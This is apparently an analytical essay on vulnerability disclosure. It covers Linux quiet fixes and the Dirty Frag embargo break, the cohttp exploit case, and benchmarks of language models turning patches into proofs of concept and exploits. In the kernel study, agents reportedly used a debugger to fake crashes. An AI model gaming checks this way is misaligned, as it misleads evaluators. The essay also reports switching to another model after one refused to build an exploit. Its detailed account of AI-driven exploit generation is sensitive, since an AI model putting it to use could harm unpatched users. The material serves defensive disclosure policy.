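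Dates can rule out some of these mistakes. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* records three dates for each vulnerability: when its details were published (*P*), when exploit code first became public (*C*), and when the first public evidence of an attack appeared (*E*). If *E* comes before *C*, the published code can't have caused the first attack. If *C* comes first, it might have, but the attack may have begun long before the evidence appeared. Published code also helps defenders recognise attacks, so a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

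Bilge and Dumitras studied data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. But a description, a patch and exploit code can appear at almost the same time. For the flaws with public code in Householder and colleagues' data, the median time to its publication was two days, although a few very late cases raised the average to 91. That leaves little time to measure the effect of disclosure without the code. Disclosure also gives attackers who already have an exploit a reason to use it more widely before people install the patch. And the 18 flaws were unusual, because attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

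Charrier and Weiner found that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws they studied from those disclosed in 2023 (about 70%) were zero-days. The first attackers in those cases did not need public code, though later ones may have used it. The sample leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, so it can't show how often publication leads to an attack.

Ready-made code probably helps people who couldn't write their own, especially while many machines remain unpatched. None of these studies separates that effect from the effects of the patch, the description and the flaw's appeal to attackers. They give some reason to doubt that removing public code would stop the most capable groups, which often attack before any is published.

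The evidence that published code speeds up defence is even weaker. Tenable argues that it does but hasn't measured the effect, and Sourcefire's eight hours are one company's estimate of the work MAPP could shorten. Microsoft could get better evidence from the reports its partners file after 30 days. It could compare how many flaws the restricted companies covered before and after July 2025, but they lost most of their advance notice along with the code, so the effect of losing the code would be hard to isolate. Comparing flaws for which partners in the same tier received a PoC with flaws for which they didn't would avoid that problem, but the result could mislead if Microsoft sends code mainly for the flaws that are hardest to detect without it.

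## Fixing bugs quietly in public repositories: Linux and OCaml in 2026

Microsoft warns its security partners in private before it publishes a patch. Linux kernel developers often post a security fix in public first, where anyone can review it, without mentioning what an attacker could do with the flaw. The companies that ship Linux learn about the danger through a private mailing list. If the badge program's author worked this way, the public description of the change might be "reject records with a bad length", and only a few trusted people would know that a long name could let an attacker run code.

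A flaw fixed quietly stays secret only until outsiders notice the fix, so Mozilla no longer relies on disguising its fixes. Linux developers had the same problem in May 2026, after a researcher publicly posted two fixes and told almost nobody how serious the flaws were.

### Why Linux developers publish the fix first

In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) calls the Linux approach "bugs are bugs". Almost any kernel bug might be usable in an attack, so developers fix every bug quickly without drawing attention to it. There are so many changes that people often miss the important ones.

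This fitted awkwardly with the private list where distributions, the companies that package Linux into complete systems, prepare their updates. In May 2022, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, asked the list to agree that a public fix does not break an embargo unless the change, or the discussion around it, reveals the security problem. Nossum (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, replied that Oracle, which ships its own version of Linux, preferred the source code and the finished updates to come out together, since attackers who comb through the change history would otherwise get ahead of users. Oracle would accept Kroah-Hartman's rule as second best. Another participant in the oss-sec discussion warned that distributions could also reveal the problem, because attackers can infer from a new kernel containing a single unexplained fix that someone thought it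 was urgent.

Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now lets the kernel's security team hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The only permitted reason is to allow for testing and large rollouts. The distributors' mailing list counts its days from the first message, whether or not a fix exists, so the kernel team urges reporters not to write to that list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Distributors may therefore be among the last to learn why a patch matters if developers have reviewed it in public.

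Embargoes on the distributors' list are already short. Openwall (2025), which hosts the list, counted 44 reports between January and July 2025, with a median embargo of seven days and a maximum of 20.

### The flaws that followed Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026, exploit code appeared for Copy Fail, a nine-year-old kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws known to be under attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026), the discovery of Copy Fail inspired the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws.

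Kim found two bugs, which became known together as Dirty Frag. One was in ESP, which handles encrypted network traffic, and the other was in RxRPC, which supports a shared file system. Most of the dates below come from the security firm Reconix (2026) and Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim privately reports the RxRPC flaw and posts a patch on a public list |
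| 30 April | Kim does the same for the ESP flaw. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports it too |
| 4 May | Chen publicly posts another patch for the ESP flaw, using the approach that developers adopt |
| 5 May | Date of the final ESP fix |
| 7 May | Kim gives the distributors' private list the details and an exploit. An outsider publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw |
| 8 May | Full details of both flaws are public |

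Kim had set a five-day embargo, according to It's FOSS's *Dirty Frag is a New Linux Exploit That Grants Root*, but the embargo broke on the day it began.

The outsider, who uses the name _SiCk_, denied that a member of the private list had leaked the details, as some people had assumed, in a message quoted in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James, 2026). The security developer Brad Spengler had publicly remarked that the ESP fix looked like Copy Fail. _SiCk_ reported then reading the fix, recognising the flaw and writing an exploit, without having seen Kim's report or known about the embargo. This is _SiCk_'s own account, but it is plausible, since the fix was public and Spengler's remark indicated what kind of flaw to look for.

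The first ESP patch had been public for a week before the distributors' embargo started, so a shorter or longer embargo would have failed in the same way. An earlier warning might have helped the distributors more, but the kernel team advises waiting for an accepted fix before warning them. Copy Fail had also made this fix unusually hard to hide, because experts were already looking for similar bugs.

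The RxRPC patch had been public for a day longer than the ESP one, but nobody seems to have noticed it, so the flaw was apparently still secret when Kim, with the distributors' agreement, published everything. Neither the kernel nor the distributions had a fix for it yet. Yee Ching Tok of the SANS Internet Storm Center, quoted by Help Net Security, said that neither flaw was reliable enough alone, but that the two together gave an attacker immediate full control on most distributions. Kim's disclosure therefore gave attackers much more than _SiCk_'s had. But it also told administrators which components to switch off until updates arrived, and people who knew about the ESP patch might soon have found the RxRPC one anyway.

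Microsoft reported limited attacks on 8 May that might have used Dirty Frag, but they might equally have used Copy Fail.

According to Kim's analysis in a message archived by Openwall (2026), the ESP fix accidentally opened up another flaw for about nine days. The people who published that flaw thought it also affected older kernels, and another participant asked which account was right. If Kim was right, several days of public review had not caught the problem.

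### Can a model recognise a quiet fix?

_SiCk_ doesn't mention AI in the account, and a human expert first drew attention to the fix. Kaufman tested whether a model could have done the same by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to each judge, without searching the web, whether the ESP change looked like a security patch.

| | With the full commit | With only the changed lines |
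|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | Certainly |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Probably |
| Claude | Yes | Probably not |

Kaufman ran each test once, had no control group, and warned readers not to give much weight to the differences between models. The missing control group matters most, because a model that called every bug fix a security patch would have scored perfectly. The question also suggested to the model that the change might be a security patch.

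Such a tool's usefulness depends largely on its false alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are security fixes, and a model catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 67 changes, and about a quarter of them are security fixes. That is too many false alarms for a maintainer who wants alerts only for emergencies, but an attacker can easily check 67 changes. Kaufman also points out that security fixes now make up a larger share of all changes, so a search finds more of them for the same effort.

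Well before 2026, researchers were building tools to detect security patches, mostly to help users find unannounced ones. *SPI*, a 2021 paper on one such tool, cites a finding that developers patch almost 70% of open-source vulnerabilities before the public databases list them. Many of those patches are easy to spot anyway, because the developer's description mentions security. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) searched the descriptions of known security patches for security-related words and found none in 15% of those for Wireshark, a network analysis tool, 37% for Linux and 99% for OpenSSL, an encryption library. Those developers weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a programmer who writes "fix length check" may simply be describing the change.

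A classifier that reads the code doesn't need those words. *PatchRNN* (2021) describes a test on three releases of the web server nginx whose published notes listed no security fixes. The researchers checked the changes by hand and found 23 that fixed security problems. Their neural network identified 10 of the 23, with no false alarms. A company relying on it to find every security fix would have missed more than half, but the result would be excellent for an attacker, who needs only one usable flaw.

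Later tools use more of the available information. *Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches* (Tang, 2023) has a language model explain each change before a classifier judges it. *Fixseeker* (Zhang and Shar, 2025) looks at how the separate edits within a fix relate to one another, because one repair often touches several places. By August 2026, a commenter on Hacker News had built a tool that watches for hidden fixes, and said, without giving figures, that GPT-5.5-class models spot them "quite reliably".

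### Ten minutes after the cohttp fix

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. Sapphire Livingstone reported a path traversal flaw in it, which let a web request reach files outside the folder a server was supposed to share. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) lists the report on 11 August 2026, the publication of the proposed fix on 14 August, and the repaired release on 20 August.

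Before fixing the flaw, Madhavapeddy tested how much an attacker would need to know, as Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*. Madhavapeddy told an AI agent roughly which part of the code to examine, without describing the bug or giving a line number. The agent found several related problems and, in under a minute, built a working exploit against a server on Madhavapeddy's own machine. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable had refused the task.

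About ten minutes after the fix went public, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving attack requests of this kind. Madhavapeddy took these as a sign that automated systems were watching public repositories, and thought ten minutes was rather slow given what the agent had done in one minute.

That may be right, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Path traversal is one of the oldest attacks on web servers, and scanners try it on sites all over the internet, regardless of what software those sites run. A request within ten minutes is surprising only if the site rarely gets such requests. If they arrive at random about once an hour, the chance of at least one in any given ten minutes is about 15%, compared with less than 1% if they arrive once a day.

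The server's logs from the previous month would show which figure is more accurate. It would also help to know whether the requests were tailored to cohttp and whether sites that don't use the library received the same ones that afternoon. Someone watching the repository would have had to guess which sites ran cohttp, though the maintainer's own site is an obvious first guess.

The experiment with the agent is better evidence, since a working exploit can't be a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy reported only one success, and the hint may have mattered less than it seemed. One Hacker News commenter suspected that an agent told of a path traversal bug would often find one even if the person had invented the rumour. If so, attackers could try every common type of bug on every library, and keeping the hint secret would protect users less than maintainers hope. Another commenter thought the main change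 was that less skilled attackers can now build exploits from patches and overheard remarks, and use them on targets that previously weren't worth the effort.

The exposure lasted longer than the six days between the public fix and the release. Around 30 August, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) still marked the cohttp package as vulnerable in every Debian version it listed.

### Shorter embargoes, private fixes or no secrecy

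Kaufman favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time. Chen reported the ESP flaw nine hours after Kim, which shows how little time a finder may have before someone else discovers the same bug. A long embargo also makes the work feel less urgent and keeps out people who could help. Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer who signs as greg k-h (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same bugs within the few days it took to merge a fix. These duplicates came from people who reported what they found, so they don't show how often attackers find the same bugs, but it would be rash to assume that attackers are much slower.

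Kaufman hopes that AI will help defenders enough to make very short embargoes practical. AI may well speed up writing the patch, but it is less clear whether it will speed up distributors and users as much.

Another option is to keep the fix itself private until the release is ready, as Cornelißen recommends. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists private development among Madhavapeddy's proposals, along with continuous releases and filters that block attacks before they reach a server. For cohttp, a private fix would have removed the six-day gap with little extra work. OCaml Discuss' *Cohttp 6.3.0 released* (2026) credits four people with reviewing the fix, and the project could have invited them to a private repository.

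Keeping fixes private gets harder when there are dozens of them. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He said on Hacker News that he was tempted to put the fixes straight into the public code, because the alternative was to keep a dozen of them on separate branches and hope they didn't conflict when merged. The project is keeping its private process for now.

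Fixing Linux bugs quietly is also difficult because many distributions ship the same fix on different days, and the first release reveals it to anyone studying the distributions that have not shipped it yet. The Linux kernel project also accepts private work only reluctantly, according to its documentation, whose newer text includes a warning that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix.

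Willy Tarreau, an open-source developer, still fixes bugs quietly but no longer delays releasing the fixes. In the discussion that Coopersmith later joined, Tarreau described removing unneeded details from a fix's description, merging the fix and releasing it immediately. He argued that embargoes leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that the people who package the software for others "definitely miss things here and there without a heads up". This is a serious problem if attackers have tools to sort through every change and volunteer packagers don't. Tarreau's method works best for users who install each release as it comes out, whatever its description says.

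The last position is to give up secrecy from the start. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), one maintainer argued that their project's embargoes were already failing because the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks and overworked developers were putting confidential reports into public AI services to get through them. Making each report public on arrival, the maintainer argued, would at least let more people help.

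The Linux kernel project now handles bugs found with AI in public but keeps their reproducers private. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wrote in May that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Under the kernel's newer rules, reporters should treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. They should mention that they have a reproducer without posting it, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

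Syzbot publishes reproducers. Withholding them makes sense if many people can find a bug but fewer can quickly produce a reliable way to trigger it, and AI models are narrowing that gap.

Openness may also discourage some people from reporting bugs. An AI company that had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, a cloud software project, complained in the same discussion that the maintainers had made a serious report public. The company said that it would not have reported the flaw had it known they would do this, and that nobody had called any of its findings duplicates. Jeremy Stanley of OpenStack, who had started the discussion, acknowledged the objection that searching with AI still takes time and money, so a bug that one person finds this way isn't necessarily easy for the next person to find. Stanley decided to keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and to be careful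 about what they typed into shared AI services during an embargo.

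## How much each artifact helps a language model reproduce a bug

Anil Madhavapeddy's agent exploited the cohttp flaw after a hint about where to look, but nobody knows whether it would have succeeded without the hint. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on many bugs, with and without such hints, and compare the results. Researchers have run similar experiments with bug descriptions, crash records, patches and their commit messages.

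The difference between the two success rates is the artifact's **added value**. For an artifact *a*, a model *m* and whatever information *I* the model already has:

added value = P(*m* succeeds with *I* and *a*) − P(*m* succeeds with *I* alone)

If a model reproduces 30 of 100 bugs from their descriptions, and 45 when it also sees the patches, the patches raise its success rate by 15 percentage points. They might help more if the model had no descriptions. For example, the badge program's diff is very useful to someone who knows only that the program has a bug, but hardly necessary if they already have the forty-letter record.

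### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects. In each task, an AI agent has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines. The tasks are set at several levels, and the agent gets more information at each level.

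| Level | What the agent gets | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the flawed version | 3.5% | |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | 9.4% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | Also a record of the crash, listing the functions and lines involved | 13.1% | 3.7 points |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code | 17.1% | 4.0 points |

These results are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 running in the OpenHands agent. They are outdated, since the best systems of 2026 solve nearly every task at level 1, but they are still useful because few other experiments add the artifacts one at a time.

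The description helped most, partly because an agent at level 0 doesn't know which bug to look for. The patch added only four points, but the agent already had the description and the crash location, which can reveal much of what a patch does.

The description also came from the patch. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the developer's message published with the fix, leaving out how the fix worked. An attacker who reads a public fix gets the message and the changed lines, usually without a crash record, but none of the four levels tests that combination. The researchers also dropped flaws whose messages were too vague, so CyberGym provides little evidence about the terse messages that accompany quiet fixes.

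The type of bug mattered more than any of the artifacts. At level 1, GPT-4.1 reproduced 43.5% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz had triggered with inputs of fewer than ten bytes, but only about 11% or less of those with longer known inputs.

### Finding the route to the flaw

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 100 flaws in open-source web applications. The models were given the information available at each of three stages of disclosure. The researchers ran each model's three attempts at a flaw on local copies of the applications and counted a success only if all three worked.

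| What the model got | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full files it changed | 21% | 34% |

Adding the patch raised GPT-4o's score by 5 points and that of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at more length before it answers, by 12. Of the eight descriptions that were enough by themselves to reproduce the bug, three explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five clearly identified the cause, and nothing else in the code interfered with reproducing the bug. So how much Microsoft's switch to written descriptions protects software depends on how general the descriptions are.

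The extra 8 and 14 points in the last row don't measure information that the developers revealed by publishing a fix. The applications were open source, so anyone could already read the old files. The models lacked those files only because of how the experiment was set up, and a modern coding agent would open them.

In 81% of GPT-4o's failures and 86% of DeepSeek-R1's, the cause was missing information about how a request gets from a public page to the flawed code. In 2008, Errata Security called finding this path the hardest part of the job. When Zhao and colleagues collected the relevant functions by hand, the success rates rose to 38% for GPT-4o and 54% for DeepSeek-R1. Step-by-step guidance, worked examples and feedback from test runs then raised them to 68% and 72%.

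A regression test that runs the whole application would show the same route, so it might help a model more than the patch does. Neither this study nor CyberGym measured that. Often, though, there is no test to copy. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Pocevolve* that 70.2% of the patches for 26,803 catalogued vulnerabilities contained no test files.

### Patches without their messages

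When Linux developers fix a bug quietly, they publish the changed lines without explaining why the change matters. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an explanation helps a model reproduce the bug. They used 100 kernel flaws from KernelCTF, a Google scheme that pays researchers for exploiting the Linux kernel. An agent received each patch and a copy of the flawed kernel to experiment on, but could not search the internet.

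The agent succeeded if it made the kernel crash. For the stronger of two models, the researchers also checked by hand that the crashes came from the right flaw. They rejected four cases in which an agent had used a debugger to fake a crash.

| | With the developer's message | Without it | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 47% | 36% | 11 points |

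The bugs were the same both times, so the difference can't come from one set being easier, but it could come from chance. When Pu and colleagues reran the Codex Max experiment unchanged, the model reproduced 11 bugs only the first time and 7 only the second. The split was more uneven when they removed the messages. 23 bugs were reproduced only with the message and 6 only without it. If the messages made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 experiments.

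A message that explains the problem helps an attacker, but leaving it out protects fewer than a third of the flaws that Codex Max could reproduce with it. In 13 cases, the developer wrote the message without acknowledging a problem that anyone could trigger. Codex Max reproduced six of those with the message and six without it. On average, its successful runs took 12 minutes and cost $2.49.

The agents also knew that each patch fixed a vulnerability, so the experiment leaves out the work of spotting a quiet fix.

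### Why added value changes as models improve

In both the web and kernel experiments, the stronger model gained more from the same artifact, probably because a patch is of little use to a model that can't follow the code around it. But the gain can't keep growing as models improve. If a model already reproduces 97% of bugs from their descriptions, all the other artifacts combined can add at most three percentage points.

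The best systems now solve nearly all of CyberGym's level 1 tasks. In the first version of the paper, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 11.9%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Mythos solved 83.1% in April 2026. By August, the security companies TrendAI and Sangfor had reached 97.0% and 93.2%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the benchmark, since depthfirst found descriptions that didn't match the patch or the known PoC. The crash record and the patch together nearly doubled GPT-4.1's success rate, but they could raise TrendAI's by at most 3 percentage points.

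Even if an artifact doesn't raise a model's success rate, it might save time and money. An agent that needs an hour with only a description might need five minutes with the patch, and that difference matters if most users will update the same day. A patch can also let a cheap model reproduce a bug that would otherwise require an expensive one.

The description may have become more valuable. Companies mostly publish level 1 scores, so it's hard to say how their systems would do at level 0. If a system found the intended bug in 20% of tasks from the source code alone and in 97% with a description, the description would add 77 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for GPT-4.1. For such a system, the most useful secret would be that a particular bug exists and roughly where it is. That secret would lose its value too once models could find most bugs without a hint.

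Tran and colleagues' results show how quickly such an estimate can go out of date. They tested models on 190 flaws in npm's JavaScript packages, giving the models the fix and the package's code but no vulnerability report. A program then ran each PoC to check that it had the intended effect.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Best result with a system that learns from failed attempts | 58.4% | 85.3% |

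Switching from the older model to the newer one added 58 points, more than the extra system added to either model. A maintainer who tested only GPT-4o-mini, with a direct request, might have concluded that four out of five patches were safe to publish early. The most expensive set-up cost about 25 cents per flaw.

The system succeeded on 71.7% of flaws when it had full reports, but that test used a larger set of 559 flaws, so the difference between 71.7% and 58.4% doesn't measure how much a full report helps.

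Attackers often have a patch before a report. Tran and colleagues studied 26,803 vulnerabilities and found that developers had committed the fix before the public catalogue entry appeared in 97.1% of cases, by a median of 18 days. The share among all vulnerabilities is probably lower, because the sample includes only entries that link to a patch on GitHub.

### Memorised answers, selected bugs and crashes

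A model's training data may include a bug's PoC, in which case the description might be enough for the model to reproduce the memorized PoC. The experiment would then overstate how much a description helps with a new bug, and might understate how much a patch helps, because the model could produce the PoC without the patch.

Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's success rates on bugs from before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of CyberGym's earlier bugs and 5.6% of the later ones. Codex Max reproduced 58.6% of the earlier kernel flaws and 52.4% of the later ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only eight of GPT-4.1's successes involved later bugs, so that comparison could have missed a fairly large effect.

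This check no longer works on CyberGym for models with more recent training data, because all the flaws were public by April 2025 and the benchmark itself came out that June. Zhao and colleagues tried a different check. They asked for PoCs using only the flaws' catalogue numbers, and the answers didn't match the flaws. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model may still recognise a flaw from its description.

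Success rates also depend on which bugs are tested. CyberGym contains only flaws that a fuzzer could trigger, and KernelCTF only flaws that a person had exploited. Pu and colleagues' agent succeeded 67% of the time on 85 kernel flaws from syzbot, compared with 56% on KernelCTF. Within KernelCTF, Codex Max reproduced 64% of ordinary flaws but only 29% of those that depended on two events happening at almost the same moment. A maintainer deciding whether to delay a test should therefore give more weight to results for similar bugs than to the average.

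Most of these experiments also measure whether a model can reproduce a bug, not whether it can exploit it. An input passes CyberGym's test if it causes the right crash, although TrendAI describes the test as requiring a "reliable, targeted exploit". The most common crash, in 30% of tasks, is a read past the end of a piece of memory, which might be of no use to an attacker. The same dispute over the word "exploit" followed the 2008 Windows study. The web and npm results are closer to real attacks, because triggering those flaws often means running the attacker's own code or commands. But Zhao and colleagues note that a database error message can be enough to count as a PoC for a database flaw.

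How much an artifact helps a model can differ greatly between reproducing a crash and building a full exploit. A crash reproducer already triggers the crash, so no experiment is needed to measure how much it helps there. How much it helps with a full exploit, which the strongest models of 2026 can sometimes build, would have to be measured separately.

### Benchmarks as collections of attacks

To test whether models can write PoCs, researchers need many bugs that they know how to trigger. CyberGym includes a working PoC for each of its flaws, and Wang and colleagues have made its data and code public. They say this poses no immediate risk, because all the data came from public sources and each flaw had been patched for at least three months. Their agents also found new flaws, 15 by the study's first version and 34 by the later one. The researchers reported these privately and said they would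 withhold the PoCs until there was a patch or 90 days had passed.

Three months is a short time for software that other products include, since Java projects and Android phones can take longer to get a fix. But OSS-Fuzz would normally have made its own reports public by then, so CyberGym probably revealed few PoCs that a determined person couldn't already get.

It added convenience by packaging each task with ready-to-run flawed and repaired versions of the software, a description, and an automatic test of whether an input works. Defenders need this to compare tools. It would also help someone train a model to write PoCs, since the test can grade millions of attempts without human help.

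Zhao and colleagues planned to release their 100 flaws with working proofs of concept (PoCs) once a journal or conference accepted the paper. They also submitted new PoCs that the models had written, and the US National Vulnerability Database and Exploit DB, a public archive, accepted 23 of them.

Pu and colleagues intend to publish their agent, and Tran and colleagues have published the prompts for theirs. Unlike a PoC, which works on one flaw, an agent can start on the next patch as soon as it appears. Other researchers need the agent to check the results, but withholding the PoCs achieves little if anyone can run the agent to reproduce them for a few dollars.

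*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader benchmark from the same Berkeley group, uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether agents can find a bug, write a PoC and produce a patch. Models are less likely to have memorised recent bugs, but including those bugs in a public benchmark is riskier because users are less likely to have installed the fixes. The organisers could keep the newest tasks private and run the tests themselves, but outsiders would then have to trust the scores.

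## From published patch to working exploit in 2026: Anthropic, Epoch AI and Google

Most experiments on language models and patches end when the model makes a program crash, but three investigations in 2026 went further. In June, Anthropic measured how often its models could turn Firefox and Windows patches into working exploits. In October, the research institute Epoch AI had a freely downloadable model attack complete copies of Firefox. In November, Google described a real attacker's system for turning web application patches into attacks.

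### Eighteen Firefox patches

For Anthropic's study, Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security patches that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026 for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each patch, the models received the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and compiled copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the regression tests from the patches and withheld Mozilla's advisories and private bug reports. The models had no internet access.

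Six Anthropic models, with their safeguards switched off, each had three attempts at writing a PoC for every patch. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 patches and the newer Opus 4.8 on 11. Mythos Preview, which was then Anthropic's most capable model and open only to selected organisations, succeeded on 14. It produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes and had finished 13 within 40 minutes, but the last took roughly three hours.

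The researchers then gave three of the models 50 attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. An attacker needs only one success, so an inconsistent model can still be useful. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. The three-attempt results may therefore understate what a patient attacker could do with the weaker models.

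In the last stage, each model started from a working PoC and had three attempts to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other two models produced none.

The median fix in this set had been public for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could have produced its first exploit 18 days before the release of Firefox 148. But they used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, so the 18 days is an estimate of what an attacker could have done at the time. They had also picked out the security patches beforehand, while an attacker would have had to find them among Mozilla's other changes. The exploits worked against SpiderMonkey alone, without the full browser's sandbox, which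 would have confined them.

### What the missing tests do and don't show

For 14 of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview needed only the patch and the basic details that came with it. Holding back the regression tests would have delayed an attacker with this model by between a few minutes and three hours, whereas Mozilla used to hold tests back until the fix had been out for at least four weeks. This supports Mozilla's view that separating a test from its patch is often not worth the effort.

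It doesn't show how much the tests would have helped, because no model received the patches with the tests included. But the results limit how many more PoCs the tests could have produced, since no model could have done better than 18 out of 18.

| Model | PoCs without the tests | Most the tests could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 4 |

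The tests could have raised Opus 4.5's success rate by at most 89 percentage points and Mythos Preview's by at most 22. The real gains might have been much smaller, since some tests check a routine without showing how a web page could reach it. These limits don't include any help a test might have given a model in turning a PoC into an exploit.

The four flaws that Mythos Preview failed to solve are the most relevant to Mozilla's current rule, which advises developers to consider a delay when a flaw is unusually hard to work out or trigger. If the model could solve all four with the tests, that would be a good argument for keeping the exception. Anthropic could easily check this by putting the tests back and rerunning the experiment.

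The experiment also can't show how many attackers would copy a finished test but wouldn't run a model on the patch. The argument for Chromium's rule depends on how many such attackers there are.

### Twenty-one Windows patches without source code

Brumley and colleagues' 2008 tool needed a recording of the program handling an ordinary input, while Anthropic's models had to work out for themselves how to reach each flaw in the Windows kernel, without source code.

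Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws from January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. Each flaw could let an ordinary user gain more control over a machine. The models received the compiled files from before and after the patch, Microsoft's published names for the functions in those files, and Microsoft's short advisory. They also received the output of standard tools that compare compiled files and translate them into something closer to source code. The researchers did not include the roughly two hours those tools took to process all the files in the models' times.

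To grade the results, the researchers rebuilt each submission and ran it as an ordinary user on a fresh copy of Windows. A PoC had to crash the machine, and an exploit had to give that user full control. A language model then checked that the program had used the right flaw and that the result didn't come from cheating, such as tampering with the test.

| | PoCs from 21 patches | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
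| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. The PoCs cost about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each, so getting from a patch to full control cost about 16 times as much as getting to a crash. Opus 4.8 came close to an exploit several times but never finished one.

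Mythos Preview triggered 86% of the Windows flaws and 78% of the Firefox ones. This suggests that keeping source code private gives much less protection than it once did. The higher Windows figure doesn't mean compiled code is easier to work with, since the flaws were different and the models also received the advisories in the Windows tests.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview wrote PoCs for 13 of those 14. Most of these PoCs only cause a crash, which isn't an exploit, so they don't contradict Microsoft's ratings. But the model gained full control through one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change.

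The study compares these times with a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The comparison may exaggerate the change. Attackers can have an exploit well before anyone sees them use it, and Errata Security estimated in 2008 that experts needed only about a day to exploit a major flaw. For a flaw that already attracted experts, a model may save only hours. It makes more difference for the other flaws in a monthly update, which experts might never have worked on.

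Many machines will still be unpatched. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Industrial equipment and medical devices can take much longer to patch, because their owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance period or for the manufacturer. An attacker would still have to find unpatched machines, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection, none of which Anthropic tested.

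### When a finished PoC is worth most

In the Firefox study, Mythos Preview wrote only three more PoCs than Opus 4.8 but four times as many exploits. Where the models got their PoCs matters when comparing how well they used them.

Xiao and colleagues started each exploit attempt with the PoC from the fastest successful run. They don't say outright whether each model used its own PoCs or all the models shared one set. But they added each model's own PoC time to its exploit time, which suggests that each model used its own PoCs.

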